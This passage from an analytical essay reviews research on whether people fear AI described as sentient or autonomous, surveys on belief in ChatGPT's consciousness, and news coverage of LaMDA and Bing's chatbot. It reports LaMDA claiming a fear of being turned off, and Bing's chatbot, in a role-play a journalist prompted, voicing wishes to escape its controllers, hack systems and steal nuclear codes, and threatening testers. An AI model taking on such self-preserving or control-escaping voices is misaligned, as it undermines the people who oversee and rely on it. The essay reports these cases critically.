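Pauketat and colleagues also ran path analyses on the fourth experiment, which test whether a description's effect on one answer could pass through another. The results were consistent with their explanation. But the analyses were exploratory and relied on correlations between people's answers, so they can't prove that perceived autonomy caused the fear. Someone who already distrusted AI might have rated Corion as more autonomous because they found AI threatening.

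Earlier research suggests the same. Pauketat and colleagues cite a study in which people who heard that an unseen being had emotions or could perceive things then said it could probably move around independently. They also cite work finding that people are more threatened by a nonhuman with qualities they consider uniquely human, such as autonomy, than by one that can perceive and feel pain, as chickens can.

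The supercomputer experiment is the main evidence that people don't always assume a feeling machine can act on its own. Readers gave the computer that felt hunger and fear the same average agency rating as the normal one, 1.83 out of 5, yet found it far more unnerving. However, the experiment's agency questions covered planning and self-control, while the Corion scale also covered deciding one's own goals. A person might think that hunger gives a computer goals without making it better at planning.

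Part of the 37-point gap may also come from the version of Corion without feelings. Readers of that version were told that Corion had no senses and couldn't perceive its surroundings. Such a machine could hardly do much on its own, so they had good reason to rate its autonomy low. No group read a neutral description that left feelings out, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from feelings raising the ratings and how much from the lack of senses lowering them.

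The third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT. Pauketat and colleagues think the change in fear could instead be due to different news coverage, which may have altered how people reacted to machines described as feeling. They also wondered whether labelling sentience and autonomy as separate had confused readers who think of them as one. The fourth experiment removed the labels, and sentience still had no effect on fear.

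Removing the labels didn't settle the larger question, because readers in the fourth experiment still learned about both capacities. The second experiment, one of the early ones, was the only one that told readers about feelings without mentioning autonomy. If it were repeated today and describing Corion as having feelings still made people more afraid, that would favour assumed autonomy as the explanation. If it didn't, the news climate or chance would look more likely.

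Outside the laboratory, people who hear that a chatbot may be conscious are seldom also told that it can't switch itself on or choose its own goals. Much like readers in the second experiment, they have to guess whether it can. If the proposed explanation is right, a story about an AI's feelings could make people more afraid without mentioning danger, and a sentence explaining what the AI can't do on its own might remove most of the effect.

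### Why sentience has the larger average effect

Pauketat and colleagues also combined the results of all four experiments, and in this analysis sentience had a larger average effect (d = 0.90) than autonomy (d = 0.70). The averages cover seven outcomes, of which perceived harm is only one, accounting for six of the 42 effects analyzed. The difference therefore does not show that people fear feeling machines more than autonomous ones.

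The first two experiments show what the other outcomes were and how much they contribute:

| Outcome | Autonomy (first experiment) | Sentience (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion seems autonomous | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Corion seems sentient | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion seems to have a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| People should treat AI well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
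| AI may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for the three bans | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| **Simple average** | **1.02** | **1.12** |

The top three rows, which all measure what people thought of Corion's mind, raise the averages the most. Some of these effects show little more than that readers remembered what they had just read. Without those rows, the average falls to about 0.3 for both descriptions.

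Pauketat and colleagues repeated their analysis without the ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience and got consistent results. But they kept the general mind rating, which includes items such as "having feelings" and correlates with perceived sentience at between 0.84 and 0.89 across the four experiments. This rating favours the description about feelings. The average for sentience is therefore larger mostly because feelings are a big part of what people mean by a mind.

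Describing Corion as having feelings did clearly increase people's moral consideration for AI. In the third and fourth experiments, people who read that Corion had feelings were more likely to agree, for example, that robots and AIs deserve respect (d of about 0.4 and 0.3 for the questions on treatment). Reading that Corion was autonomous had a similar but mostly smaller effect, of a little over 0.2 in both experiments. Either capacity alone raised moral consideration compared with a Corion that had neither, and having both added little more.

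So autonomy made people slightly more afraid of AI and slightly more concerned about how humans treat it, after reading a single page about an assistant that chose to study the wind. In AIMS, people who feel threatened by AI tend to care less about its treatment, but the Corion results suggest that both attitudes can increase together.

### From an office assistant to a takeover

Corion is very different from an AI that could seize a power grid. It does sums in an office, and the most it does with its autonomy is read about the weather. Readers might react much more strongly to autonomy in a system with access to weapons, or to a machine that could refuse orders, as the robots in the 2017 video supposedly could.

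Corion's feelings in the story are also mild. It enjoys a breeze and spends the afternoon contented. Nothing suggests that it dreads being switched off or hates the people who use it, feelings that would give an AI a motive to resist its makers. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to a contented machine than to a resentful one like those in science fiction. The sentient version also had "unlimited sensing capacities", which could sound like surveillance and may have worried some readers for reasons unrelated to feelings.

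Pauketat and colleagues also point out that some kinds of AI are harder to picture than others. A calculator has neither feelings nor autonomy, a robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy but no feelings, and *Star Trek*'s android Data has both. It's much harder to think of a machine that feels but can't act on its own. Their example is organoid intelligence, which uses brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Readers who couldn't imagine such a machine may have assumed that Corion had some autonomy, regardless of the description.

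The measure of harm is also broad. It doesn't separate fear of a takeover from worries about jobs or lies. Unlike the measure in the robot study, it doesn't separate realistic threats from identity threats either. All the participants came from Prolific, so the effects could be larger or smaller in the general public.

The experiment in *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* comes closer to measuring fear of disaster. People who learned about social networks where AI agents talk to each other without direct human involvement saw AI as more of an existential threat, especially if they used AI heavily. This autonomy is more sinister than Corion's, because agents that talk among themselves could also plan together. A closer test of the science-fiction story would describe an AI that already runs part of a power grid, then vary separately whether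 it sets its own goals and whether it is terrified of being switched off.

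## Chatbot use, belief in AI minds and trust

The AIMS survey found that people who see more mind in AI tend to find it slightly less threatening. Chatbot use may be part of the reason, since someone who talks to a chatbot every day might start to think it has a mind and also get used to having it around. Using a friendly chatbot for a month makes AI in general seem more conscious, but it's unclear whether it also makes people less afraid.

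### Belief in ChatGPT's experience and how often people use it

The estimate that two thirds of Americans see some consciousness in ChatGPT comes from a July 2023 survey, eight months after the chatbot's release. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third chose 1, and the average rating was about 26.

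Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* begins by claiming that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans", but an average of 26 doesn't support that. The headline is also wrong about the sample, which was US adults in general, not only ChatGPT users.

People who used ChatGPT more gave it higher ratings. In the University of Waterloo's press release, Colombatto took this to show that "a conversation alone" can lead people to see a mind in something very unlike themselves. In an interview reported in *Tool or conscious entity?* (McKenzie, 2024), she was more cautious, saying that people who already think ChatGPT is conscious might choose to use it more. She had expected frequent users to see ChatGPT as a tool and give it lower ratings.

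Later surveys confirm that most people don't completely rule out consciousness in ChatGPT, but the share varies. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 Americans in July and August 2024. They found that 57% chose a rating above 1, the bottom of the scale, and half of the sample answered 6 or lower. The researchers suspect that the drop from 2023 reflects a different sample rather than a change in opinion. In Poland, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* found that 74% of 1,736 people chose a rating above 1.

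The link with use has been less consistent. In 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, digital assistants such as Siri, and companion apps such as Replika, which simulate a friend or partner. How often people used chatbots had no detectable relation to how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, but people who used companion apps more often rated it as more conscious. Each step up an eight-level scale of companion app use, from never to more than once a day, went with a rating 4.5 points higher, or about 32 points over the whole scale. However, people were rating ChatGPT, not their companion.

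By then a typical participant used a chatbot about once a week, so using one may no longer have been a sign of enthusiasm. Companion apps were still unusual, and more than half of the sample had never tried one.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, compared 101 ChatGPT users with 101 Replika users. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. In the Replika group, 28% thought that AI was already sentient, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT group. These are some of the differences in average ratings:

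| | Higher group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience of their own chatbot | Replika users | 1.09 |
| Trust in AI in general | Replika users | 0.36 |
| Caution about AI in general | ChatGPT users | 0.45 |
| Perceived threat from AI in general | ChatGPT users | 0.26 (not significant) |

The group that saw more mind in AI was also more trusting and, if anything, less threatened, which matches the pattern in AIMS. But both groups were heavy users, so the amount of use can't explain the differences. Replika users also had less education and lower incomes, reported more depression, and were more inclined to believe that machines can have a spirit. Any of these differences could affect how they see AI.

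Manoli and colleagues also found that, within each group, people who felt more connected to their chatbot, or more like it, saw AI in general as less threatening. The correlation was −0.25 for ChatGPT users and −0.32 for Replika users, after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI, general attitudes to it and the tendency to see human traits in machines. Feeling close to a chatbot may reassure people about AI as a whole, or people who fear AI may feel less close to the chatbots they use.

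### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which consults the public about AI, runs an international survey called the Global Dialogues. According to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part over seven rounds. The organisation reports that 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious.

That figure combines two different experiences. If a chatbot detects from a curt message that its user is upset, the user may feel understood without thinking that the chatbot feels anything. An AI can also seem conscious for a moment without the user believing that it is, just as people can flinch at a film without believing that anything is about to hit them.

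When asked what would convince them, 58.3% of respondents chose adaptive behaviour and 36.5% chose simple statements of empathy. Believers mentioned an AI that gradually changed its tone or asked unprompted questions. Users are more likely to notice such behaviour over many conversations. Sceptics mostly said that a bot can't be conscious, without discussing its behaviour. More chatbot use might therefore persuade people who are open to the idea but hardly affect those who think it impossible.

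Beliefs about AI consciousness differ greatly by region. In Arabic-speaking regions, 93–100% agreed with a statement that described AI as a "well-oiled machine" and denied that it is conscious, compared with 19–22% in Southern Europe. The Collective Intelligence Project thinks that scepticism is a shared cultural norm in some places, while belief tends to come from personal experience.

The regional percentages may be based on few people. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports 1,052 participants in 68 countries for the round on relationships with AI, or about 15 per country. If the percentages come from that round, the contrast is probably real but the exact figures are unreliable.

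### Trusting a chatbot's advice

People who see a mind in AI might fear it less because they trust it more, but it matters what they trust it to do. Colombatto and colleagues tested whether their 410 participants would act on ChatGPT's advice. Each person answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, saw what they were told was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own.

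The advice actually came from people who had taken an earlier quiz, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When it contradicted a participant's first answer, which happened in 39% of cases, the participant switched 58% of the time.

Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and enjoyment. The average ratings were 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the intelligence scale. People who rated it higher on experience took its advice slightly less often.

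The separate consciousness rating reflected both intelligence and experience, and its correlation with taking advice was −0.10. The data provided strong evidence against a positive relation, but were inconclusive about whether there is a small negative relation or none.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased. Comșa similarly suggests that an AI with human traits may seem to have human flaws. Both ideas make sense for a task like a quiz about populations, but someone who wants advice about a divorce might prefer an adviser that seems to have feelings.

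People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow it. This may be because being willing to confide in a chatbot is different from trusting its competence. In a study by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users were far more willing than ChatGPT users to confide in their chatbot, for example by admitting their worst mistakes (d = 1.20), but the two groups hardly differed in how much they trusted their chatbot's competence (d = 0.05).

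Surveys of AI risk rely on stated trust, which could explain much of the lower fear among people who see a mind in AI. Given how closely trust and perceived risk were linked in the AIMS supplement, a correlation of 0.25 between perceived mind and trust would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.11 between perceived mind and risk, close to the −0.15 in the main waves. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differ. Trust and threat can also overlap by definition, as in the trust scale that Manoli and colleagues used, which includes the item "It is risky to interact with AI."

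People can trust a chatbot with facts or secrets and still fear an AI takeover. Someone may rely on ChatGPT for homework, for example, but worry about what a much more powerful system would do.

### Three explanations for the lower fear

There are at least three ways to explain why people who see more mind in AI might fear it less. Using chatbots could make people see a mind in them and also put people at ease. People who are already at ease with AI could choose to use it more, and come to see a mind in it as a result. Or seeing a mind in AI could itself make AI seem friendly. All three predict the same correlation in a survey that questions each person once, but they make different predictions about experiments:

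| Explanation | If researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot | If researchers make AI seem to have more of a mind, without changing use |
|---|---|---|
| Use affects both attitudes | Perceived mind rises and fear falls | Fear stays the same |
| People at ease choose to use AI | Perceived mind rises but fear stays the same | Fear stays the same |
| Seeing a mind is reassuring | Fear falls if perceived mind rises | Fear falls |

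The best evidence that chatbots can change beliefs about AI minds comes from a UK experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 adults to talk to one of five versions of the language model Llama for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal.

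After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions rated AI assistants 11 points higher out of 100 for how conscious they seem than people who had talked to the cold ones. They also scored 5 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious and has feelings. In a parallel study, participants had only one session and answered the same questions a month later. The two groups then differed by less than 1 point in their belief that AI really is conscious, which is small enough to be due to chance.

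Everyone in the month-long study used a chatbot, so the study shows the effect of a chatbot's warmth rather than of chatbot use itself. But chatbots have been getting warmer; when Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, the scores rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. Regular users might therefore come to see more mind in AI even if they use it no more than before.

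The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that a single process leads users both to see a mind in AI and to feel at ease with it. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because they had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Familiarity increased the appeal of the chatbots that did less to encourage belief in AI consciousness. However, the main results don't cover how threatening people found AI, and the engagement ratings can't stand in for this because a person can find a chatbot dull without fearing it.

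In AIMS, exposure to AI explained little of the lower fear, which counts against both explanations that involve use. But the exposure measure also included following news about AI. If using AI reassures people and news alarms them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

How humanlike a chatbot seems also depends partly on the user. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among those who chatted, people who had wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more humanlike. Self-selection can't explain this, because participants hadn't chosen Replika. The finding suggests that people who seek out companion apps may be especially ready to see a mind in them. It doesn't show that these people were less afraid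 of AI to begin with. To find that out, researchers would have to measure fear before people started using chatbots.

In the Corion experiments, describing the assistant as able to feel did not noticeably reduce perceived harm. This is evidence against the idea that seeing a mind in AI reassures people, at least when that mind consists mainly of feelings. But reading a paragraph about someone else's machine may not reassure people the way a familiar chatbot does. Perceived intelligence seems more likely to reassure people than perceived feelings. It was associated with taking advice in the trust study, and half of the perceived-mind score in the main AIMS waves is about thinking and being rational.

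The existing data therefore support the claim that talking to a warm chatbot leads people to see more mind in AI, but they can't show which of the three explanations accounts for the lower fear. Guingrich and Graziano's public data may help, since they also measured positive and negative attitudes to AI. If participants answered those questions after the three weeks, comparing the Replika group with the word-game group would show whether using a chatbot makes people more at ease with AI.

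## News coverage of LaMDA and Bing's chatbot, 2022–2023

Many people read about chatbots that seemed to have feelings before ever using a chatbot. Two of the biggest stories were about Google's LaMDA, in June 2022, and Microsoft's Bing, in February 2023. LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being turned off, but the suggestion of danger came mainly from reporters, who compared it with machines in films. Bing's chatbot wrote that it wanted to be alive and would like to steal nuclear codes, after a journalist had asked it to describe its darkest desires.

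### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's system for building chatbots. In autumn 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. Nitasha Tiku told his story in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Washington Post, 11 June 2022). During a conversation about religion, Lemoine noticed the chatbot writing about its rights and personhood, and he came to believe that it was a person. He said he had reached this conclusion in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist, and had then run experiments to try to prove it.

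In April 2022, Lemoine sent Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA might be sentient. Two senior managers looked into his claims and rejected them. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and complained about Google to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and eventually fired him, according to Pass in *The LaMDA Moment*. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told the Washington Post that there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)".

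*Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) is mostly an interview with the chatbot. In the passage that reporters quoted most, Lemoine asked what LaMDA was afraid of, and it replied that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off". He asked whether that would be something like death, and it said it would be "exactly like death for me". Lemoine's questions had introduced both fear and death, and only the idea of being turned off came from LaMDA.

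Lemoine led LaMDA more directly near the start of the conversation, when he told it he was assuming that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Richard Fikes, a Stanford computer scientist, said in The Stanford Daily's *Is Google's AI sentient?* that LaMDA was like an actor who takes on any persona people ask for, and that Lemoine had asked for a sentient one through his questions.

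When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said that Tiku had never treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. But if LaMDA gave people the answers they seemed to want, its claim to Lemoine that it was a person was no better evidence than its denial to Tiku.

The interview is also less natural than it looks, because Lemoine and a collaborator assembled it from nine conversations on two days, reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions. One of LaMDA's replies was that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. Lemoine himself told LaMDA that its replies often described things it couldn't have done, such as being in a classroom.

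All this makes the interview poor evidence that LaMDA felt anything. It also contains hardly any threat to people. LaMDA wrote that it didn't want to be "an expendable tool" and that it felt as if it were falling into a future "that holds great danger", but both remarks were about danger to itself. It also made up a fable in which a wise owl, representing LaMDA, protects the forest animals from a monster with human skin, which LaMDA wrote stood for life's difficulties. A reporter looking for menace could have used the monster, but Tiku's article doesn't mention it.

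### Whether the coverage was about welfare, danger or gullibility

Lemoine was mainly concerned with LaMDA's welfare. Before he lost access to his Google account, he messaged 200 colleagues, calling LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asking them to take good care of it, but nobody replied.

Much of the coverage was about human gullibility. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) said the story mattered because people have always been eager to see human traits in machines, and machines were becoming more persuasive. Kahn's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (2022) reported harsher reactions from experts. The psychologist Gary Marcus called Lemoine's claim "nonsense on stilts", and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside.

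Experts disagreed about who was responsible for Lemoine's mistake. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, called it "a wake-up call" about how easily people confuse creativity, intelligence and consciousness, but didn't think OpenAI had added to the confusion. The linguist Emily Bender thought companies like OpenAI had encouraged it by hyping their models. She had a point, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted in February 2022 that large language models may be "slightly conscious". Blaise Aguera y Arcas, one of the two managers who rejected Lemoine's claims, had also just argued in The Economist that neural networks were making progress towards consciousness.

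Kahn thought the suspension got more attention because Google had already forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models.

Critics who discussed danger usually meant harms other than takeover, and thought AI could cause them without feeling anything. Mitchell told Tiku she worried about what would happen as the illusion of a mind affected more people. Critics quoted in ZDNet's *Sentient?* feared that excitement about sentience would distract from the real problems of AI projects. Vice called Google's AI biased and terrible, but not sentient, in its headline.

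The idea of a machine turning on people came mainly from science fiction. The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022), a reprint of a Guardian report, described the exchange about being turned off as "eerily reminiscent" of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The report explained that the film's computer, HAL 9000, refuses to obey its human operators because it fears they are about to switch it off. LaMDA had expressed a similar fear but hadn't refused to do anything. Newser opened its summary with "Have our computer overlords arrived?" and suggested that a sentient LaMDA might be the first step in a science-fiction nightmare.

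DW illustrated its story with a friendlier film machine, Johnny 5, the robot from *Short Circuit* who tries to convince people that he is conscious. Lemoine's collaborator had also compared LaMDA to Johnny 5 during the interview. HAL and Johnny 5 both have feelings, but by choosing one over the other, a reporter tells readers whether to fear the machine or feel sorry for it.

Techdirt's *Google AI Fracas Shows How The Modern Ad-Based Press Tends To Devalue* accused the Post of starting a moral panic to attract clicks with the message that "new technology is very scary." It also complained that the press often portrays AI as almost a HAL or a Skynet, the murderous computer network in *The Terminator*. The criticism seems unfair to Tiku, who mentioned dystopian science fiction only in passing and quoted several people who thought Lemoine was wrong. It fits Newser better. Techdirt also predicted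 that people would go on believing in Google's sentient AI for years, but the share of AIMS survey respondents who thought sentient AI existed hardly changed between 2021 and 2023.

Even a sceptical article can make a chatbot sound like a person. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) identifies anthropomorphic language in the Post report, including the statements that Lemoine "noticed the chatbot talking about its rights" and that the AI "was able to change Lemoine's mind". Such phrases are hard to avoid in a readable account of a conversation, but because they are in the reporter's own voice, readers may give them more weight than Lemoine's opinions.

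### What Kevin Roose asked Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft let a small group of testers try a new chatbot in its Bing search engine, built with OpenAI technology. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours on 14 February. Two days later he published the transcript and a column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023).

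The conversation started peacefully. The chatbot said it felt good about its rules and didn't want to change any of them. When Roose asked what stressed it out, it mentioned harmful requests, which it claimed made it feel "sad and angry".

Roose then asked what the chatbot's "shadow self" was like, using the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of ourselves where we hide our darkest traits. The chatbot replied that it didn't know whether it had one. Roose suggested that a shadow self might want to change the chatbot's rules, and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible". It agreed to try, but asked him to remember that "this is not the real me". It then wrote that its shadow self would be tired of being controlled by the Bing team and would want to be free, independent, powerful, creative and alive.

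Most of those wishes are about autonomy. In the same reply, the chatbot wrote that it wanted to touch, taste and smell things, which is closer to experience. Before Roose had asked about destruction, it also wrote that it wanted to "destroy whatever I want", which hints at violence.

The chatbot made specific threats only after more prompting. Roose asked it to name a destructive act that its shadow self might enjoy, and it wrote a list that included hacking and propaganda, but the message vanished. He asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical, and it gave six suggestions, such as deleting Bing's data and spreading malware. He then asked whether the shadow self wanted "something darker, and even more extreme". The chatbot wrote a list that included making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and that message also vanished. Roose sent nine messages between the chatbot's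 answer about being alive and its answer about nuclear codes.

The transcript contains only Roose's summary of that last list, so readers can't check its wording. When the chatbot returned to the subject later in the conversation, it wrote about persuading nuclear plant employees to hand over access codes, whereas "nuclear codes" may make readers think of missiles.

That answer followed the part of the conversation that came closest to describing an AI takeover. Roose told the chatbot that its makers were probably scared it would become too powerful and betray them. It agreed and claimed that other AI systems had already betrayed their creators, an idea it presumably got from fiction. He then asked what it could do without any rules. Among other things, it said it could "hack into any system on the internet, and control it". Roose told his readers that it could talk about such acts but not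 carry them out.

These questions explain much of the dark talk. Roose acknowledged this, saying that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and that his questions might have made an unhinged response more likely. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, blamed the conversation's length and said that teasing a model "down a hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Microsoft might try limiting conversation length. An article on the AI Incident Database website compares the conversation to improvised comedy, in which an actor accepts whatever a partner proposes and adds to it.

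But the chatbot could also be hostile without being asked about a shadow self. Other testers had got into arguments with it, and Roose wrote that it had threatened some of them for trying to break its rules. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists his post "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", from the day before Roose's column. Roose also didn't ask for the most famous part of the conversation, in which the chatbot said it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He described it as coming out of nowhere, although he had just told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it.

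### What the headlines selected

Headlines emphasized different parts of this conversation. The New York Times introduced Roose's column with the declaration of love, but titled the transcript "I Want to Be Alive", followed by a devil emoji. The emoji, which came from the chatbot, makes a wish that could sound sad look sinister. Fortune's (2023) headline mentioned love, being alive and breaking free, but not weapons.

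Fox News ran Silverstein's *Bing's AI bot tells reporter it wants to 'be alive'*, whose full headline also included "steal nuclear codes" and "deadly virus". The headline listed a wish for life together with an interest in weapons of mass destruction, although nine messages separated them in the conversation. It also presented a description of a hypothetical shadow self as the chatbot's own wishes.

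The headline's quotation marks are also misleading. "Be alive" is in the transcript, but "steal nuclear codes" comes from a message that Roose could only summarise. The Fox News article gave some of the missing context by explaining that Roose had asked about a shadow self, but people who saw only the headline would not have known this.

### Who joined feelings and danger

The two stories reached a similar combination by different routes:

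| | LaMDA | Bing's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke of feelings | Lemoine asked about them, and the chatbot claimed to have them | Roose asked about them, and the chatbot claimed to have them |
| Who spoke of danger to people | Reporters and critics | Roose asked for destructive acts, and the chatbot listed them |
| Who joined the two | Reporters, by mentioning HAL and "computer overlords" | The chatbot, while playing the part Roose had suggested, and then headline writers |
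| Whether the person talking to it thought it was sentient | Lemoine did | Roose did not |

Roose's reaction shows that a person can fear AI without believing it is sentient. The conversation disturbed him so much that he had trouble sleeping, yet he wrote that he knew the chatbot was not sentient. He worried that such technology would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and might eventually carry out dangerous acts itself.

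Lemoine later linked the two stories. At the end of February 2023 he wrote in Newsweek that Bing's chatbot "might be sentient", though he hadn't used it (Fortune, 2023). In the same article he called AI the most powerful technology since the atomic bomb, but the harm he described was more ordinary. According to Futurism, he worried that companies were using poorly tested technology to give information to large numbers of people, and he compared this to the Cambridge Analytica data scandal at Facebook.

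Fox News then described Lemoine as an engineer whom Google had fired after he "blew the whistle on the danger" of AI. This implied that he had been worried about what AI would do to people, though in 2022 he had mainly been trying to protect LaMDA.

The coverage of these two chatbots contains at least five ways to join feelings and danger:

- A reporter compares a chatbot's feelings to those of a dangerous machine in a film, as the Guardian did with HAL.
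- A headline lists a wish to be alive next to a threat, and readers have to guess how they are connected.
- One person talks about both, as Lemoine did in Newsweek, even if he doesn't think that one leads to the other.
- A story gives the machine's feelings as its motive for causing harm. The shadow self was tired of people controlling it and wanted to escape.
- A critic warns that people will come to harm because they wrongly believe a machine has feelings.

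A news article gives readers a reason to think that feelings would make a machine more dangerous only if it describes a motive, and a chatbot's answer in a role-play is weak evidence that it has that motive. A comparison or a list contains no argument, but it may still leave an impression on readers. Researchers can test for that only by experiment.

### What large studies of AI news have counted

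Two chatbots can't show what AI news is usually like. Larger studies count how often certain themes come up across thousands of articles.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The articles date from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, which covers both episodes. The researchers left out sites that require a subscription, so the sample includes the coverage that followed on other sites but not Tiku's report or Roose's column.

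The researchers used software to label the type of situation described in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and who played which part in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, the software labels the situation as a warning and the artists as the people giving it. They then compared the two halves of the year using the labels that involved danger, such as warnings, weapons and risky situations.

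The share of articles with at least one of these labels rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of articles about AI rose much faster, from an average of 132 a month to 842. By these figures, the sites went from publishing about 50 articles a month that touched on danger to about 377.

A sentence can have a danger label without AI being the danger, as when an article is about AI that detects fraud. So two people read 200 of the labelled sentences from each half of the year. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of sentences before ChatGPT's release and 64% after it, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud, but vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to 28% of sentences by one person's count and 30.5% by the other's.

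Ryazanov and colleagues also counted sentences that gave AI a human role, such as thinking or speaking. Their share of the sentences about AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33%, although their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because coverage grew so much. The early share was high partly because of a fad for articles about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. More than a fifth of the early sentences that gave AI a human role came from these articles.

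The share of stories about danger rose while the share about humanlike machines fell. If stories about humanlike machines were driving the growth in stories about danger, the two shares would probably have risen together. This is only weak evidence against a link, because the human-role measure is a poor guide to talk of feelings. It counts "AI said" and "AI thinks", which don't imply that AI feels anything. It would also miss a sentence like "LaMDA said it was scared", because the software searched for the word "AI" in the human role. It did catch some of the LaMDA coverage, including a remark about the soul from Lemoine's interview, which the paper gives as an example of AI as a speaker.

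Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a wider sample to find out which dangers the news covers. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 168 outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported negative effects of AI, 16,312 in all, and sorted those effects into categories. These are the shares of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each of the six main ones:

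| Category of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category includes human extinction and loss of control over AI, with examples such as AI causing war or launching nuclear weapons, so it is broader than AI takeover. It accounts for 7.2% of the articles about AI's harms, or about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample.

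Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the articles about harms in Europe and the Middle East, and was rarest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). These figures are approximate because GPT-4o made errors in sorting the effects. When Allaham and colleagues checked it against about 1,000 effects that two of them had sorted by hand, it correctly identified at least 70% of the effects in each of the six categories, but it also put many effects into categories the researchers hadn't chosen for them.

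None of the six categories covers harm to AI itself. An article about Lemoine's wish to protect LaMDA would therefore count only if it also mentioned a risk to people or the environment.

Neither study counted how often AI feelings and AI takeover appear in the same article. Ryazanov and colleagues measured danger and humanlike wording separately, and Allaham and colleagues didn't measure talk of AI feelings. Their figures therefore can't show whether the combination in the Fox News headline was typical.

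A study that counted mentions of AI feelings and AI takeover would also have to allow for coincidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 articles mention AI feelings and 70 mention takeover. If the themes were unrelated, about 7 articles would mention both, so finding 30 would suggest that journalists tend to put them together. Researchers would still have to read those 30 articles, because the count would include an article that compared LaMDA to HAL as well as one that dismissed both sentience and takeover as fantasies.

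## News coverage of Claude in 2026

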